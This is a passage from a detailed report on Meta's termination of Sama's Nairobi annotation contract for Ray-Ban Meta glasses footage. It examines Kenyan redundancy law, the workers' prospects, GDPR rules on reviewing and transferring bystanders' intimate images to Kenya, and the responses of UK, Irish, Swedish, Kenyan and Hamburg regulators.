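The timing makes it likely that the Swedish report influenced the decision, as does Meta's pause, which Meta linked to the workers' concerns. The timing is much less useful for judging the motive, because a client could have acted within seven weeks whether it had discovered a security problem, was embarrassed or wanted revenge. Even proof that Meta had decided before 27 February would not rule out retaliation, because Meta took two months to answer the reporters' questions and so knew about their investigation long before they published.

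Ending a whole contract would be a clumsy way to punish about 30 people whose names Meta presumably didn't know, but it could warn everyone else who does this work, even if Meta never intended it to. Contractors already know that a client can end their contract. When Sama dismissed the moderator Daniel Motaung in 2019, it wrote in its letter to him that he had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk (Vota, 2026, *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*). Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

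The report probably contributed to the end of the contract, but the public evidence that Meta meant to punish anyone is weak. The most useful document would be Meta's termination notice, which would give the date and might show whether Meta accused Sama of a breach or just used a right to leave early. The contract would show what the standards were, and the audits and the correspondence from the pause would show whether Meta had complained about them. Sama also had to explain the redundancies in a letter to a Kenyan labour officer, and the letter may contain Sama's account from before the public argument began. A court hearing a claim over the job losses could order the companies to produce these documents.

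### What Kenyan law requires

Under section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act 2007, an employer planning redundancies must give at least a month's notice of the reasons for the job losses and their extent to the local labour officer and to the employees or their union. The Act states the one-month period only for union members, but the Court of Appeal held in 2013 that other staff are entitled to it too. The employer must choose whom to dismiss by seniority, skill, ability and reliability. It must also pay for unused leave, give a month's notice of termination or a month's wages instead, and pay severance of at least 15 days' wages for each completed year of service.

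Sama said it had followed Section 40 and notified the relevant parties. The Oversight Lab, the rights group, disagreed, saying that Sama had given notice on 16 April and told workers to leave the building by 22 April. "A redundancy cannot be undertaken within less than five days," the group said in a statement quoted by HapaKenya (2026), presumably counting only working days.

However, workers can be sent home before their employment ends. In Kenya Law's *Mitsumi v Q-Sourcing Limited & another* (2025), a redundancy case involving another outsourcing firm, a witness for the employers described giving a worker 30 days' notice and then paying a month's wages instead. Sama could have sent people home and kept paying them until mid-May, which might have been lawful. But Kamau (2026) reports in *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* that the layoffs were due at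 the end of April. If the jobs ended then, the workers had about two weeks' warning instead of a month, and a payment in place of the final notice would not necessarily make up for that.

Sama would also need to show that the jobs had become unnecessary. Kenya's employment court ruled in June 2026 that employers must prove this (Techweez, *Labor Court Sets Tougher Bar for Firing Workers as Redundant*, 2026). Restructuring alone is not enough (Ndege, *Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs*, 2026). Sama could easily prove it for annotators on the cancelled project. This would be harder for the rest of the 1,108 workers, and Sama might have to show, for example, that their jobs depended on Meta's money in some other way.

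Kenyan law gives a whistleblower in this position little protection. The Employment Act bars an employer from dismissing someone for making a well-founded complaint against it, and the Bribery Act 2016 protects people who report bribery. Neither clearly covers an annotator who tells a newspaper what a client's customers filmed.

A client can also retaliate without the employer doing anything wrong. Even if Meta withdrew the work in retaliation, Sama could truthfully tell a court that it cut the annotators' jobs because it had no work left for them. Former moderators avoided this problem when they challenged Sama's 2023 job cuts, because they accused both companies. They said the redundancies were a way to penalise them for organising, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

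The annotators' best chance of holding Meta responsible may be to argue that Meta was their employer in practice, as a Kenyan judge found in the moderators' case. Grace's account would help if other workers or records confirmed it, because an ordinary customer does not monitor a supplier's staff when they go to the bathroom. The workers could also rely on Kenya's constitution, which guarantees fair labour practices and binds private companies as well as the state. Either argument could become harder to win if the law changes. The Oversight Lab said in April that the Senate had recently passed a bill that would give technology companies immunity for rights violations.

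### What happened to the workers

When Sama announced the redundancies, it had not yet told staff what they would receive, according to TechTrendsKE's *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies* (2026). The amount it eventually paid is not public.

The legal minimum is small. Vota cites research that found workers at Sama's Nairobi centre stayed an average of 25 months in 2020. Someone with two completed years would be owed 30 days' wages in severance, or about $238 on Sama's lowest salary in Kenya. A month's pay instead of notice would double that. Workers whose contracts Sama had renewed every six months might first have to show that those contracts added up to completed years.

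A randomised trial provides some evidence about their chances of finding other work. The economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar ran it with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who received the training and a referral to a job at Sama later earned 37% more a month than the comparison group. Those who received only the training were no better off after two and a half years. People who had worked at Sama and then left also reported higher earnings, so other employers may have valued the experience.

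But those people left one at a time, while Sama was hiring, and those who leave by choice may have the best prospects. As Vota points out, nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 people with the same skills start looking for work in the same month. The trial suggests that the benefit came from the job and not from the course, which is a reason to worry about the 1,108.

No court appears to have ruled on the April redundancies. The lawsuit by MAE and 29 other former workers is mainly about trauma and exploitation. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers want someone held accountable for their working conditions. In November The Oversight Lab called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Ngugi reports that it objected to workers having to pursue a contractor while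 the client keeps the benefit.

*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 9 November that Sama was closing down and selling its assets. Sama blamed lawsuits in a letter to its creditors. Losing Meta probably made its position worse, since WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* (2026) describes Meta as its biggest client. In April, Sama had promised continuity for the rest of its business, which by its own count employed more than 5,000 people worldwide.

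The liquidation could leave former staff competing with Sama's other creditors for its remaining assets. Even workers who win in court may collect only part of what Sama owes them, which makes it much more important for them to establish that Meta is liable too. The liquidation could also affect the evidence. A liquidator normally takes over a company's records and has less reason than Sama's managers did to protect the relationship with Meta, but records can get lost when a company closes.

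### Where the annotation work went

Vota writes that Meta moved the work elsewhere but doesn't say where, and Meta does not appear to have said either. Meta has many options, including Scale AI, a large American annotation company of which it bought 49% in 2025, but there is no public evidence that footage from the glasses went there.

Human review continued after the contract ended. Meta was still defending its use of contractors in July. In September, five months after the redundancies, it gave wearers the setting that stops people from viewing their pictures. The setting would have had little purpose if nobody were still viewing them.

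Human review therefore continues after the end of the contract, but with different reviewers and probably in a different place. A new team would see the same kinds of scenes unless Meta improved its filters or more wearers opted out. Their employer might treat them better than Sama treated its annotators, or monitor them more closely. Outsiders may find it harder to learn which, because anyone now doing the work can see what happened in Nairobi after some of Sama's staff talked to reporters.

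## European law on sending the footage to Kenya

No public evidence shows whether pictures taken in Europe reached the annotators in Nairobi. The Swedish reporters asked Meta but got no direct answer. So nobody outside Meta and Sama can tell whether European law covered any of the scenes the workers described.

A hypothetical case can still show what the law would require. Suppose a wearer in Sweden asks Meta AI about something in the bedroom while their partner is undressing, and an annotator in Nairobi later opens the footage. The footage would more likely be a still image than a video clip, because Meta doesn't offer Live AI in Sweden, but the same rules cover both.

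Most of those rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to Meta's service for people in the EU even if the review happens in Kenya. It generally doesn't apply to what Meta's American company does with the data of customers in the United States, so it may have little bearing on the videos if most of them came from North America.

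### Who is responsible for the picture

Meta is almost certainly the controller under the GDPR, meaning the body that decides why and how personal data is used. It designed the assistant, decided to keep the pictures and hired contractors to review some of them. For users in the EU, the responsible company is Meta Platforms Ireland. Sama was a processor, a body that handles data on the controller's instructions. There is no sign that Sama used the pictures for its own purposes, such as developing its own annotation software, which would have made it a controller for that use.

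The wearer probably has no duties under the GDPR. Article 2 exempts what people do in "a purely personal or household activity", and asking an assistant a question in your own bedroom fits that description well. The exemption is narrower outdoors. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Czech homeowner couldn't rely on it for a security camera that also filmed the street. A wearer who regularly films strangers in public might not be able to rely on it either. The exemption doesn't affect criminal law, and secretly photographing someone in their home can be a crime in Sweden.

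The wearer's exemption doesn't cover Meta. According to Recital 18, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the GDPR, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household activities. The partner would therefore have no GDPR claim against the wearer but could have one against Meta.

Blurring the partner's face would probably not change this. Data is personal if someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, including combining it with other information. Anyone who can tell which account a bedroom picture came from has a good chance of working out who is undressing in it. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, adopted guidelines on when data is anonymous. According to the law firm Sorainen, the test is whether anyone can isolate one person's record, link it to other records or infer something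 about the person. A picture that Meta can link to the wearer's account would be hard to treat as anonymous under that test.

Sama could argue that the picture was anonymous to it if its annotators had no way to find out whose it was. The Court of Justice accepted in September 2025 that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. But it also held that a controller's duty to inform people depends on whether the controller itself can identify them, so this argument would not help Meta much.

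### The legal basis for review and training

A controller needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 for each purpose it uses personal data for. Answering the wearer's question is the easiest purpose to justify, because Meta has a contract with the wearer to provide the assistant. The partner is not a party to that contract, so Meta would have to rely on its "legitimate interests" to use the partner's data, even to produce the answer.

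Human review and AI training are separate purposes. Meta could hardly argue that they are necessary for its contract with wearers, because the setting it introduced in September 2026 lets wearers use the assistant without them. Meta would therefore need consent or legitimate interests as its legal basis.

Meta chose legitimate interests as its legal ground when it began training its AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, describes Meta's interest as an economic one in developing and marketing a new AI product. A company relying on this ground must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

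Improving the assistant is a lawful aim. It is more debatable whether Meta needs customers' pictures to do it, because Meta could pay volunteers or ask wearers to donate particular pictures. Meta could reply that volunteers' pictures don't match ordinary use. That argument may be good enough for a picture of a houseplant, but a court seems very unlikely to accept it for a picture of someone undressing at home who doesn't know about the camera and gains nothing from the review.

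Meta must choose a legal basis before it knows what a picture shows. It can't justify sending every picture to reviewers on the ground that most are harmless. Article 25 requires a company to build data protection into its product and to use by default only the data each purpose requires. That default also covers who can see the data. Automatic screening might satisfy this requirement if it worked well, but leaving human review on until the wearer finds the setting to turn it off is harder to defend.

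Article 35 also requires a company to write an assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, particularly if the processing uses new technology. A camera worn on the face in people's homes, with strangers reviewing some of the pictures, seems a clear case. If Meta made an assessment, it should show whether the company foresaw pictures like this one and what it planned to do about them, but no such assessment appears to be public.

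Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, a Vienna privacy group that has brought several cases against Meta, thinks the company needs explicit consent to train AI on such footage. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* quotes her as saying that "if this happens in Europe", both transparency and a legal basis are missing.

Consent under the GDPR must be informed, specific, freely given and expressed by a clear action. Saying "Hey Meta" is a clear action, but a wearer who says it is asking for an answer and hasn't thereby agreed to let a contractor look at the picture. Meta must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and must make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. Even valid consent from the wearer would not cover the wearer's partner, because one adult can't normally consent for another.

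Sardeli also argues that people lose control of their material once it has gone into an AI model. This is largely right for material used in training. Meta can delete a picture from its files, but that doesn't remove what a model has learned from it, and retraining a large model for one person would be very expensive. The argument is less true of pictures that annotators use only to check the assistant's answers, because those don't have to be used for training and Meta could delete them after counting the mistakes.

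### Sex life and health

Article 9 gives extra protection to some kinds of data, including data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation. Companies may not use such data unless an exception applies, and neither a contract nor a legitimate interest is an exception. For pictures from someone's bedroom, the only realistic exception is explicit consent from the person shown.

A recording of people having sex is plainly data about their sex lives. A picture of someone undressing is less clear, because people undress for many reasons and Article 9 doesn't mention nudity, but the Court of Justice reads the article broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could be covered, because it indirectly revealed the official's sexual orientation. A picture of the wearer's partner undressing in the wearer's bedroom might reveal the sexual orientation of both.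 A visible scar, or a box of tablets beside the bed, could reveal something about their health.

The bank card images that annotators described get no extra protection under Article 9, which doesn't cover financial data. Meta would still need a legal basis for using them and would have to keep them secure.

Courts have been unsympathetic to the defence Meta could offer, that it never wanted intimate pictures and has no use for them. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when it collects them, the whole set falls under the ban if it contains even one sensitive item. Austria's Supreme Court took a similar approach in a case brought by Max Schrems, noyb's founder. According to JURIST's *Austria supreme court rules Meta’s personalized ads unlawful* (2025), it rejected Meta's arguments that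 it didn't collect sensitive data intentionally and had no technical means of separating it. The court required explicit, informed and freely given consent. The case concerned advertising, but a company that can't tell which of its pictures are intimate is in much the same position.

Applied strictly, this rule would cause trouble for any assistant with a camera. If the partner was in view, Meta might break the law simply by having a computer identify the plant behind them. A court might try to avoid that result, perhaps by treating a picture that a computer analyses and immediately deletes more leniently than one that Meta stores and shows to people. Article 9 makes no such distinction. But even a court that allowed the computer analysis would have good reasons to forbid storing the picture and showing it to people, which exposes the partner much more and does nothing to answer the wearer's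 question.

### The Cologne ruling

Meta's best precedent is a German decision about public posts. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training its AI on the posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. One of its arguments was that Meta had not shown a legitimate interest, according to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*. The court refused the request on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to begin.

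The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and did not need consent. They found no equally effective but less intrusive way to train the AI, since training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably make fully anonymous. heise online's *Urgent decision* reports that users had also known about the plan since the year before and could object. The law firm Freshfields (2025) calls the ruling convincing and says it fits the views of the Irish data protection authority, Meta's main regulator in the EU.

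Much of this reasoning depends on the posts being public. Article 9 has an exception for sensitive data that the person it describes has "manifestly made public". The court applied it to users who post about their own health or sexuality, because they should know that anyone can read a public post and that search engines can find it. But the partner in the bedroom published nothing, and the wearer sent the picture only to an AI assistant.

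The court's treatment of other people's sensitive data could help Meta more. A user's public post may reveal that a friend has cancer, even though the friend did not choose to publish that. The judges held that the Article 9 ban applies to such data only once the friend asks Meta to remove it from the post or the training data. They took the idea from a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice on Google's search results. If the same rule applied to the glasses, Meta could use pictures of bystanders until somebody complained.

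That would be a poor fit. The friend can find a public post and ask Meta to take it down, but the partner can't see the picture and probably doesn't know it exists, so a right that depends on making a request would be of little use to the partner. The judges were not entirely sure of the idea even for public posts, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*.

The decision is also a weaker precedent than some accounts suggest, because it came in urgent proceedings, where a court makes only a summary assessment. The judgment is final, but heise online reports that the parties can still assert their rights in separate main proceedings.

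A Berlin court was much stricter about data that users hand over about other people. It ruled that Meta had no legal basis for handling non-users' data through Facebook's "Find Friends" feature, because those people had no reason to expect Meta to collect or store it. Digital Watch's *Meta data processing ruled unlawful in Germany* reports that the ruling is under appeal. The feature involved personal details, not pictures, but the situation is closer to the one in the bedroom because one person uses a Meta product and Meta receives private information about another who has not agreed to it.

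### What Meta must tell the wearer and the partner

Under Article 13, Meta must tell the wearer why it collects the picture, on what legal basis, how long it will keep it and who will receive it, or at least what kinds of recipient. It must also disclose any plan to send the picture outside the EU and explain how the picture will stay protected there. Article 12 requires this information to be concise, easy to find and in plain language.

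Meta says its privacy notice discloses human review, according to *Eyes Wide Open?*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. But the clause covers all of Meta's AI services and is several links away from the policy for the glasses, so it is not easy to find. The European policy that took effect in March 2026 also leaves pictures out of its list of data used to improve products. This was a serious omission if Meta was using Swedish pictures that way. Otherwise, the policy was accurate, and the wearer in the example had less to worry about.

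Meta explains its data transfers in very general terms. The Decoder quotes the company as telling users that their data moves around the world because Meta "operates globally". Guidance that European regulators adopted in 2018 says companies should generally name the countries involved, and naming Kenya would tell a Swedish wearer much more.

Sardeli raises a more basic concern about transparency, that people may not realise the camera is on when they talk to the assistant. An accurate privacy policy may not be enough to inform them, so Meta might also need to alert wearers at the time, for example with a spoken notice that the assistant has taken a picture.

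Meta's duties to the partner depend on whether it collects the picture directly from them. The closest case also comes from Stockholm. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR* (2025), a press release on the judgment, describes a public transport company whose ticket inspectors wore body cameras. The Swedish data protection authority fined the company for telling passengers too little. The company argued that it had collected the data indirectly, which would have given it more time and different duties.

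The court disagreed, ruling that filming someone is direct collection even if the person does nothing and doesn't know about it. The company therefore had to give passengers certain information immediately. It could put the most important points on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easy to reach.

If the same rule applies to the glasses, Meta will have trouble complying. The wearer's partner can't learn from the capture light who is collecting the picture or why, and on newer models the light may stay dark when the wearer asks the assistant a question. Posting a sign on the bedroom door is not a realistic way to inform the partner.

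Meta could answer that the transport company's own staff wore the cameras, whereas the person wearing its glasses is a customer. If so, Meta gets the picture from the wearer, and the more flexible rules of Article 14 apply. Meta would normally have up to a month to inform the partner, but would have to do so before first sharing the picture with another recipient, such as Sama. It wouldn't have to inform the partner individually if that was impossible or took disproportionate effort. Since Meta usually doesn't know who the partner is, it could probably use this exception, provided it protected the partner's interests in other ways, such as by publishing the information.

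Both readings are possible. The court said collection is indirect when the controller has no direct contact with the person and gets the data from another source, which seems to describe Meta and the partner. But it also held that observing someone is direct collection, and Meta's assistant determines when the glasses take the picture. Article 14 would be more workable, but it would give the people with the least control over the glasses the weakest right to know about them.

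### The contract with Sama

A controller may use only processors that can guarantee proper protection, and Article 28 sets out what their contract must contain. The contract must specify the type of data, the people concerned, and the purpose and length of the work. The processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, including on transfers abroad, keep the data secure, get permission before hiring another processor, and let the controller audit it.

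The article requires anyone who handles the data to be bound to confidentiality, so Meta and Sama would have had to impose some secrecy on the annotators if European pictures were involved. This duty protects the people in the pictures. It doesn't require silence about pay, working hours or the filter's failures, and it doesn't allow a contract to stop anyone from answering a regulator's questions.

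Sama also had a duty to warn Meta immediately if it thought an instruction broke EU data protection law. If its annotators told their managers about unblurred faces or people who seemed unaware of the camera, Sama should have considered whether it could lawfully carry on. If they were too afraid to report these things, as several told the newspapers, this safeguard was not working. Correspondence between the two companies would show whether Sama ever raised the matter.

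When the work ended, Sama had to return or delete any European data, whichever Meta chose. This duty has become more important since Sama began closing down and selling its assets. There is no evidence that Sama kept any pictures, and they may never have left Meta's own systems. But Meta, as controller, should be able to show what happened to them.

A failed filter might also count as a data breach, because the GDPR's definition includes a security failure that leads to unauthorised disclosure. A company must normally report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours. Meta could argue that the disclosure was authorised because the annotators had permission to view the material. That argument would be weaker if Meta's instructions allowed them to see only pictures with the faces removed.

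### Getting the picture to Nairobi lawfully

Even with a legal basis and a proper contract, Meta would need a lawful way to transfer the picture to Kenya. This would apply even if the file stayed on a server in Europe and the annotator only viewed it on a screen, because the European Data Protection Board treats a processor's remote access from another country as a transfer.

The simplest route is an adequacy decision, an EU finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to be sent there freely. Kenya had none when the Swedish newspapers published, and still has none. Talks began in May 2024, and Šimek, the EU's deputy ambassador, announced them at a conference in Nairobi as the first of their kind in Africa. Immaculate Kassait, Kenya's data commissioner, hoped for a decision in 2025 because Kenyan law largely mirrors the GDPR, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU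 Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement*.

On 16 November 2026, Kassait and McGrath, the European commissioner responsible for data protection, announced progress towards an arrangement in which the EU and Kenya would recognise each other's data protection (*Joint press statement by Michael McGrath*, 2026). Negotiators have finished the technical talks, but both sides still have to adopt formal decisions, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026). Eight days after the announcement, that formal stage had not yet begun, according to the European Commission's *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue*.

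The EU opened its formal procedure for Brazil in September 2025 and adopted the decision in late January 2026 (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). At the same pace, Kenya could have its decision in the spring of 2027. The decision would make Nairobi more attractive to European companies that outsource work, but it would come too late for Sama. It would not make earlier transfers lawful or give Meta a legal basis for showing anyone the partner's picture.

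Companies could legally send data to Kenya without an adequacy decision if they used other safeguards under Article 46. The usual safeguard is a set of standard contractual clauses written by the European Commission. The company receiving the data promises to protect it to European standards, and the people whose data it is can enforce many of those promises themselves. Meta and Sama may well have signed such clauses, but their contract is not public.

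Signing the standard clauses is not enough, because a contract between two companies doesn't bind a government. The Court of Justice made this point in July 2020 in *Schrems II*, a case that Schrems had brought about Facebook's transfers to the United States. The court upheld the clauses but struck down the EU's arrangement with the United States at the time, mainly because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data and Europeans had no effective way to challenge it.

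A company that uses the clauses must therefore check whether the other country's law and practice would stop the recipient from keeping its promises. Protection there must be "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. If it isn't, the company must make up the difference with extra measures or stop the transfer. In 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion over Facebook transfers to the United States that relied on standard clauses.

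Meta would have had to examine when Kenya's police and intelligence services can demand data, whether a court supervises them, and whether a Swede could complain effectively. The successful end of the adequacy talks suggests that a careful assessment could have come out in Meta's favour, since the Commission looks at similar questions. It doesn't show that Meta made one, or that Kenyan law and practice were good enough when the picture was sent.

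If the assessment had found a gap, Meta would have had few ways to close it. The usual extra measure, encryption with the key kept in Europe, works for a company that only stores files abroad, but annotators have to see a picture to label it. Meta could have removed more detail from the pictures or sent the European ones to reviewers inside the EU.

Article 49 allows some transfers without these safeguards, for example if the person explicitly agrees after learning of the risks. These exceptions are meant for special situations and would not suit a steady flow of pictures to a contractor. The partner also had not agreed to anything.

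### Pictures that go through the United States

The Swedish picture might have gone from Meta's Irish company to its American one before it reached Sama. Meta could have justified that first transfer fairly easily, because it has joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The framework replaced the arrangement that the court had struck down, and in July 2023 the Commission adopted an adequacy decision for American companies that join it. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025.

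Meta would still have faced limits on sending the picture on. Article 44 extends the transfer rules to data that moves from one non-EU country to another, so a company can't escape them by sending the data through another country first. Under the framework, an American company that passes data to a contractor must limit what the contractor may do with it and require the same level of protection by contract. It must also take reasonable steps to check that the contractor complies, and it can be liable if the contractor does not.

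The route therefore affects which documents Meta needs. If the data went straight from Ireland to Kenya, a regulator would ask for the standard clauses and the assessment of Kenyan law. If it went through the United States, the regulator would also ask for the American company's contract with Sama and evidence that Meta had checked on the work. Meta could not defend either route by citing the adequacy decision for the United States.

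### Whether the location matters

An unnamed Meta executive has argued that it doesn't matter where the data goes as long as it is equally well protected there. Petra Wierup, a lawyer at the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, similarly told the Swedish newspapers that if Meta is the controller, the protection must not be weaker when subcontractors outside the EU handle the data.

The two statements differ mainly in that the executive takes equal protection for granted, while Wierup points out that Meta has to ensure it. The executive is correct if the protection is equal, but the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the controller. Meta would therefore have to produce the contract, the transfer assessment and its audit results, none of which it has published.

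Location also affects how easily anyone can check the work. A Swedish inspector can enter an office in Stockholm but needs the Kenyan authorities' help to enter one in Nairobi. A badly paid annotator on a short contract may be less likely to report a problem than one with a secure job, although this depends as much on the employer as on the country.

For the partner, though, the executive has a point. Being seen undressed by a stranger is no less intrusive in Stockholm than in Nairobi. Moving the work to Sweden would solve the transfer problem, but Sardeli's objections would still apply, because they concern what Meta told people and whether it had a right to use the picture at all. Her objections are more important, and much of the coverage has paid too much attention to Kenya's lack of an adequacy decision.

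### How a wearer could find out

Under Article 15, a wearer in Sweden, or anyone else, can ask Meta directly whether it holds their data and who has received it, including recipients outside the EU. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice ruled that people can normally insist on the recipients' names instead of a general description such as "service providers". A processor like Sama counts as a recipient. Meta would have a month to reply, or up to three months if the request is complicated.

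Meta might still answer that it can't name the recipients, if it kept no record of which wearers' pictures it sent to which contractor. That answer would be informative, because a company that can't trace intimate pictures will have trouble proving that it protected them.

The partner has the same right but would find it harder to use. Meta could reply that it can't tell who is in the picture, and the partner would then have to supply details that helped Meta identify the person in it. If the wearer asked for copies, Meta might also hand over a picture of the partner undressing that the wearer had never seen. Article 15 allows Meta to withhold a copy that would harm someone else's rights, but Meta would first have to notice that the picture could cause such harm.

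Nobody appears to have published a reply from Meta to such a request about the glasses. A data protection authority could learn more, because it can order Meta to hand over its records of processing and its contracts even if nobody in the pictures has complained.

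## What data protection authorities and EU lawmakers have done

The data protection authorities of the UK, Ireland, Sweden and Kenya have the closest connection to the case. Only Kenya's has confirmed a formal investigation into the Ray-Ban glasses, and it did not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. Regulators elsewhere in Europe have published opinions and advice that do not bind Meta.

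| Authority | Action and date | Legal force | Public result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Letter to Meta, March 2026 | Request for information | None announced |
| Ireland | Letter to Meta, March 2026 | Request for information | None announced |
| Sweden | Guidance on smart glasses, online by October 2026 | Advice | No known investigation |
| Kenya | Investigation, confirmed 31 March 2026 | Formal investigation | No known findings |
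| Hamburg | Report, 10 September 2026 | Opinion, not an order | Found that Meta usually lacks a legal basis for training AI on bystanders |
| European Data Protection Board | Statement, 13 October 2026 | Not binding | Preliminary guidance for makers and wearers |
| Netherlands | Advice to consumers, 19 November 2026 | Advice | Told people not to buy camera glasses for general use for now |

### Letters from the UK and Ireland

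Within days of the Swedish report, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) told the BBC that the claims were "concerning" and that it would ask Meta how it was meeting its obligations under UK data protection law, according to TechRound. By 5 March, the ICO and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had written to Meta, Figueiredo and Brandstätter reported.

Some accounts have presented the British letter as an investigation. The Star's *Kenya probes Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses privacy concerns* (2026) repeats a statement by The Oversight Lab, the Kenyan rights group, that Meta is under investigation in the UK. Ngugi (2026) writes in *Kenya Opens Probe Into Meta Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* that Kenya was joining the UK and the United States in "formally examining" the company. The ICO can issue an information notice, which legally obliges a company to answer, but it has not announced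 one in this case.

Meta's reply, if it sent one, is not public. The ICO received a request to release its correspondence with Meta about smart glasses, and its disclosure log entry, ICO's *IC-487988-F4L7* (2026), lists the outcome on 30 March as "Information withheld". This suggests that the ICO held some correspondence, perhaps only its own letter.

The ICO has announced no outcome since. Meta's British privacy policy that took effect on 12 October, seven months after the letter, still allows the company to use pictures sent to the assistant to improve its products. Meta introduced the setting that lets users refuse human review in September, but there is no public sign that the letter prompted it.

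The Irish letter could have wider consequences, because the DPC is Meta's lead data protection authority in the EU. Under the GDPR, a company operating in several member states deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main European establishment, which for Meta is Ireland. The DPC would run any inquiry and draft the decision. Other national authorities could object to the draft, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, would settle any dispute.

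The DPC has not announced a formal inquiry into the glasses. It does much of its work on AI by questioning companies privately, often before they launch a product. *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026) counts about 180 AI products and services that the DPC discussed with companies between 2021 and 2025. Most of those discussions ended in recommendations. The DPC may therefore have obtained changes from Meta privately, or it may have accepted Meta's explanations and done nothing more.

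When Facebook launched its first Ray-Ban camera glasses in 2021, the Irish DPC and its Italian counterpart both worried that wearers could film people without their knowledge, according to ITPro's *Irish DPC threatens probe over Facebook’s Ray-Ban smart glasses*. Those glasses had no AI assistant that could answer questions about a picture, so the concern was about what the wearer would do with the footage.

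On 4 December 2026, the DPC (2026) published a statement on AI training, mainly about AI agents that people connect to their email or direct messages. It does not mention glasses. Several companies, which the DPC does not name, had planned to train their models on data from private messages and have now promised not to. The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion that breaks the GDPR, for both users and non-users.

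A wearer's partner may not know that an AI company is receiving a picture of them, just as someone writing to a friend who uses an AI agent may not know that an AI company is receiving the message. But a question to Meta AI is not a private message between two people, and the DPC has not extended its conclusion to pictures. The DPC also told the companies that they may train on sensitive data, such as health data, only in full compliance with the GDPR, as the law already requires. Its statement covers only training, so it does not settle whether a contractor may look at a picture to check the assistant's answer.

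### Sweden's limited role

Although the story began in Sweden, there is no public sign that the Swedish authority, IMY, has investigated the glasses. One of its lawyers, Petra Wierup, told the newspapers what the law requires, and IMY has a page of guidance for individuals on smart glasses. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) cites that page in a footnote to support the point that people may object to being near such glasses because they dislike the possibility of being filmed.

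IMY would normally have to pass a complaint about Meta to Ireland's data protection authority. It could act alone only in urgent cases, and only in Sweden for up to three months. Norway's authority used that power against Meta's behavioural advertising in 2023. IMY would have a stronger case for using it if someone could show that pictures from Sweden were reaching reviewers, but Meta has not said publicly whether they are.

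### Kenya's investigation

Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) confirmed on 31 March 2026 that it had "already commenced investigations" into the glasses. Tongola (2026) reports in *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses* that the ODPC is examining how Meta handles identifiable information, particularly to train AI, and has promised to publish its findings.

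The ODPC says it acted on its own initiative, but the Oversight Lab had petitioned it on 6 March, and more than 150 organisations and individuals signed a letter supporting the petition, according to Ngugi. The Oversight Lab wanted to know whether people recorded by the glasses had agreed to the use of their images, voices and conversations for AI training. It also raised concerns about covert filming, citing a Russian man accused of secretly recording women in Kenya and other African countries.

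Kenya's data protection regulator, the ODPC, may be better placed than any in Europe to examine the scenes the annotators described. Kenya's Data Protection Act 2019 covers companies established in Kenya that process personal data there, even if the people in the data live elsewhere. The ODPC could ask what Sama did with footage from an American bedroom, which the GDPR probably doesn't cover. Sama's records might also show which countries the footage came from.

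Kenya's Data Protection Act caps fines at 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, so a fine would matter little to Meta. An order to change how companies handle such footage in Kenya could have more effect, although Meta has already ended its work with Sama.

The investigation has become harder. Sama is closing down, and its former staff may be difficult to find. The ODPC is also changing its leadership. *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya’s Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait* (Ngugi, 2026) reported on 9 November that the National Assembly still had to vet Chelagat. A new commissioner could finish the work quickly or give it a lower priority.

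The EU has a reason to watch the result, because the European Commission must consider whether Kenya has an independent and effective data protection authority before adopting an adequacy decision for the country. An investigation of one of the world's largest technology companies would be a good test of that, but no findings are publicly available so far.

### Hamburg takes the glasses apart

Hamburg's data protection authority published the most detailed official examination of the glasses, a 53-page report, on 10 September 2026. Its staff took apart a 2023 Ray-Ban Meta, monitored the companion app's network traffic and asked Meta for copies of the data it held, according to PPC Land (2026).

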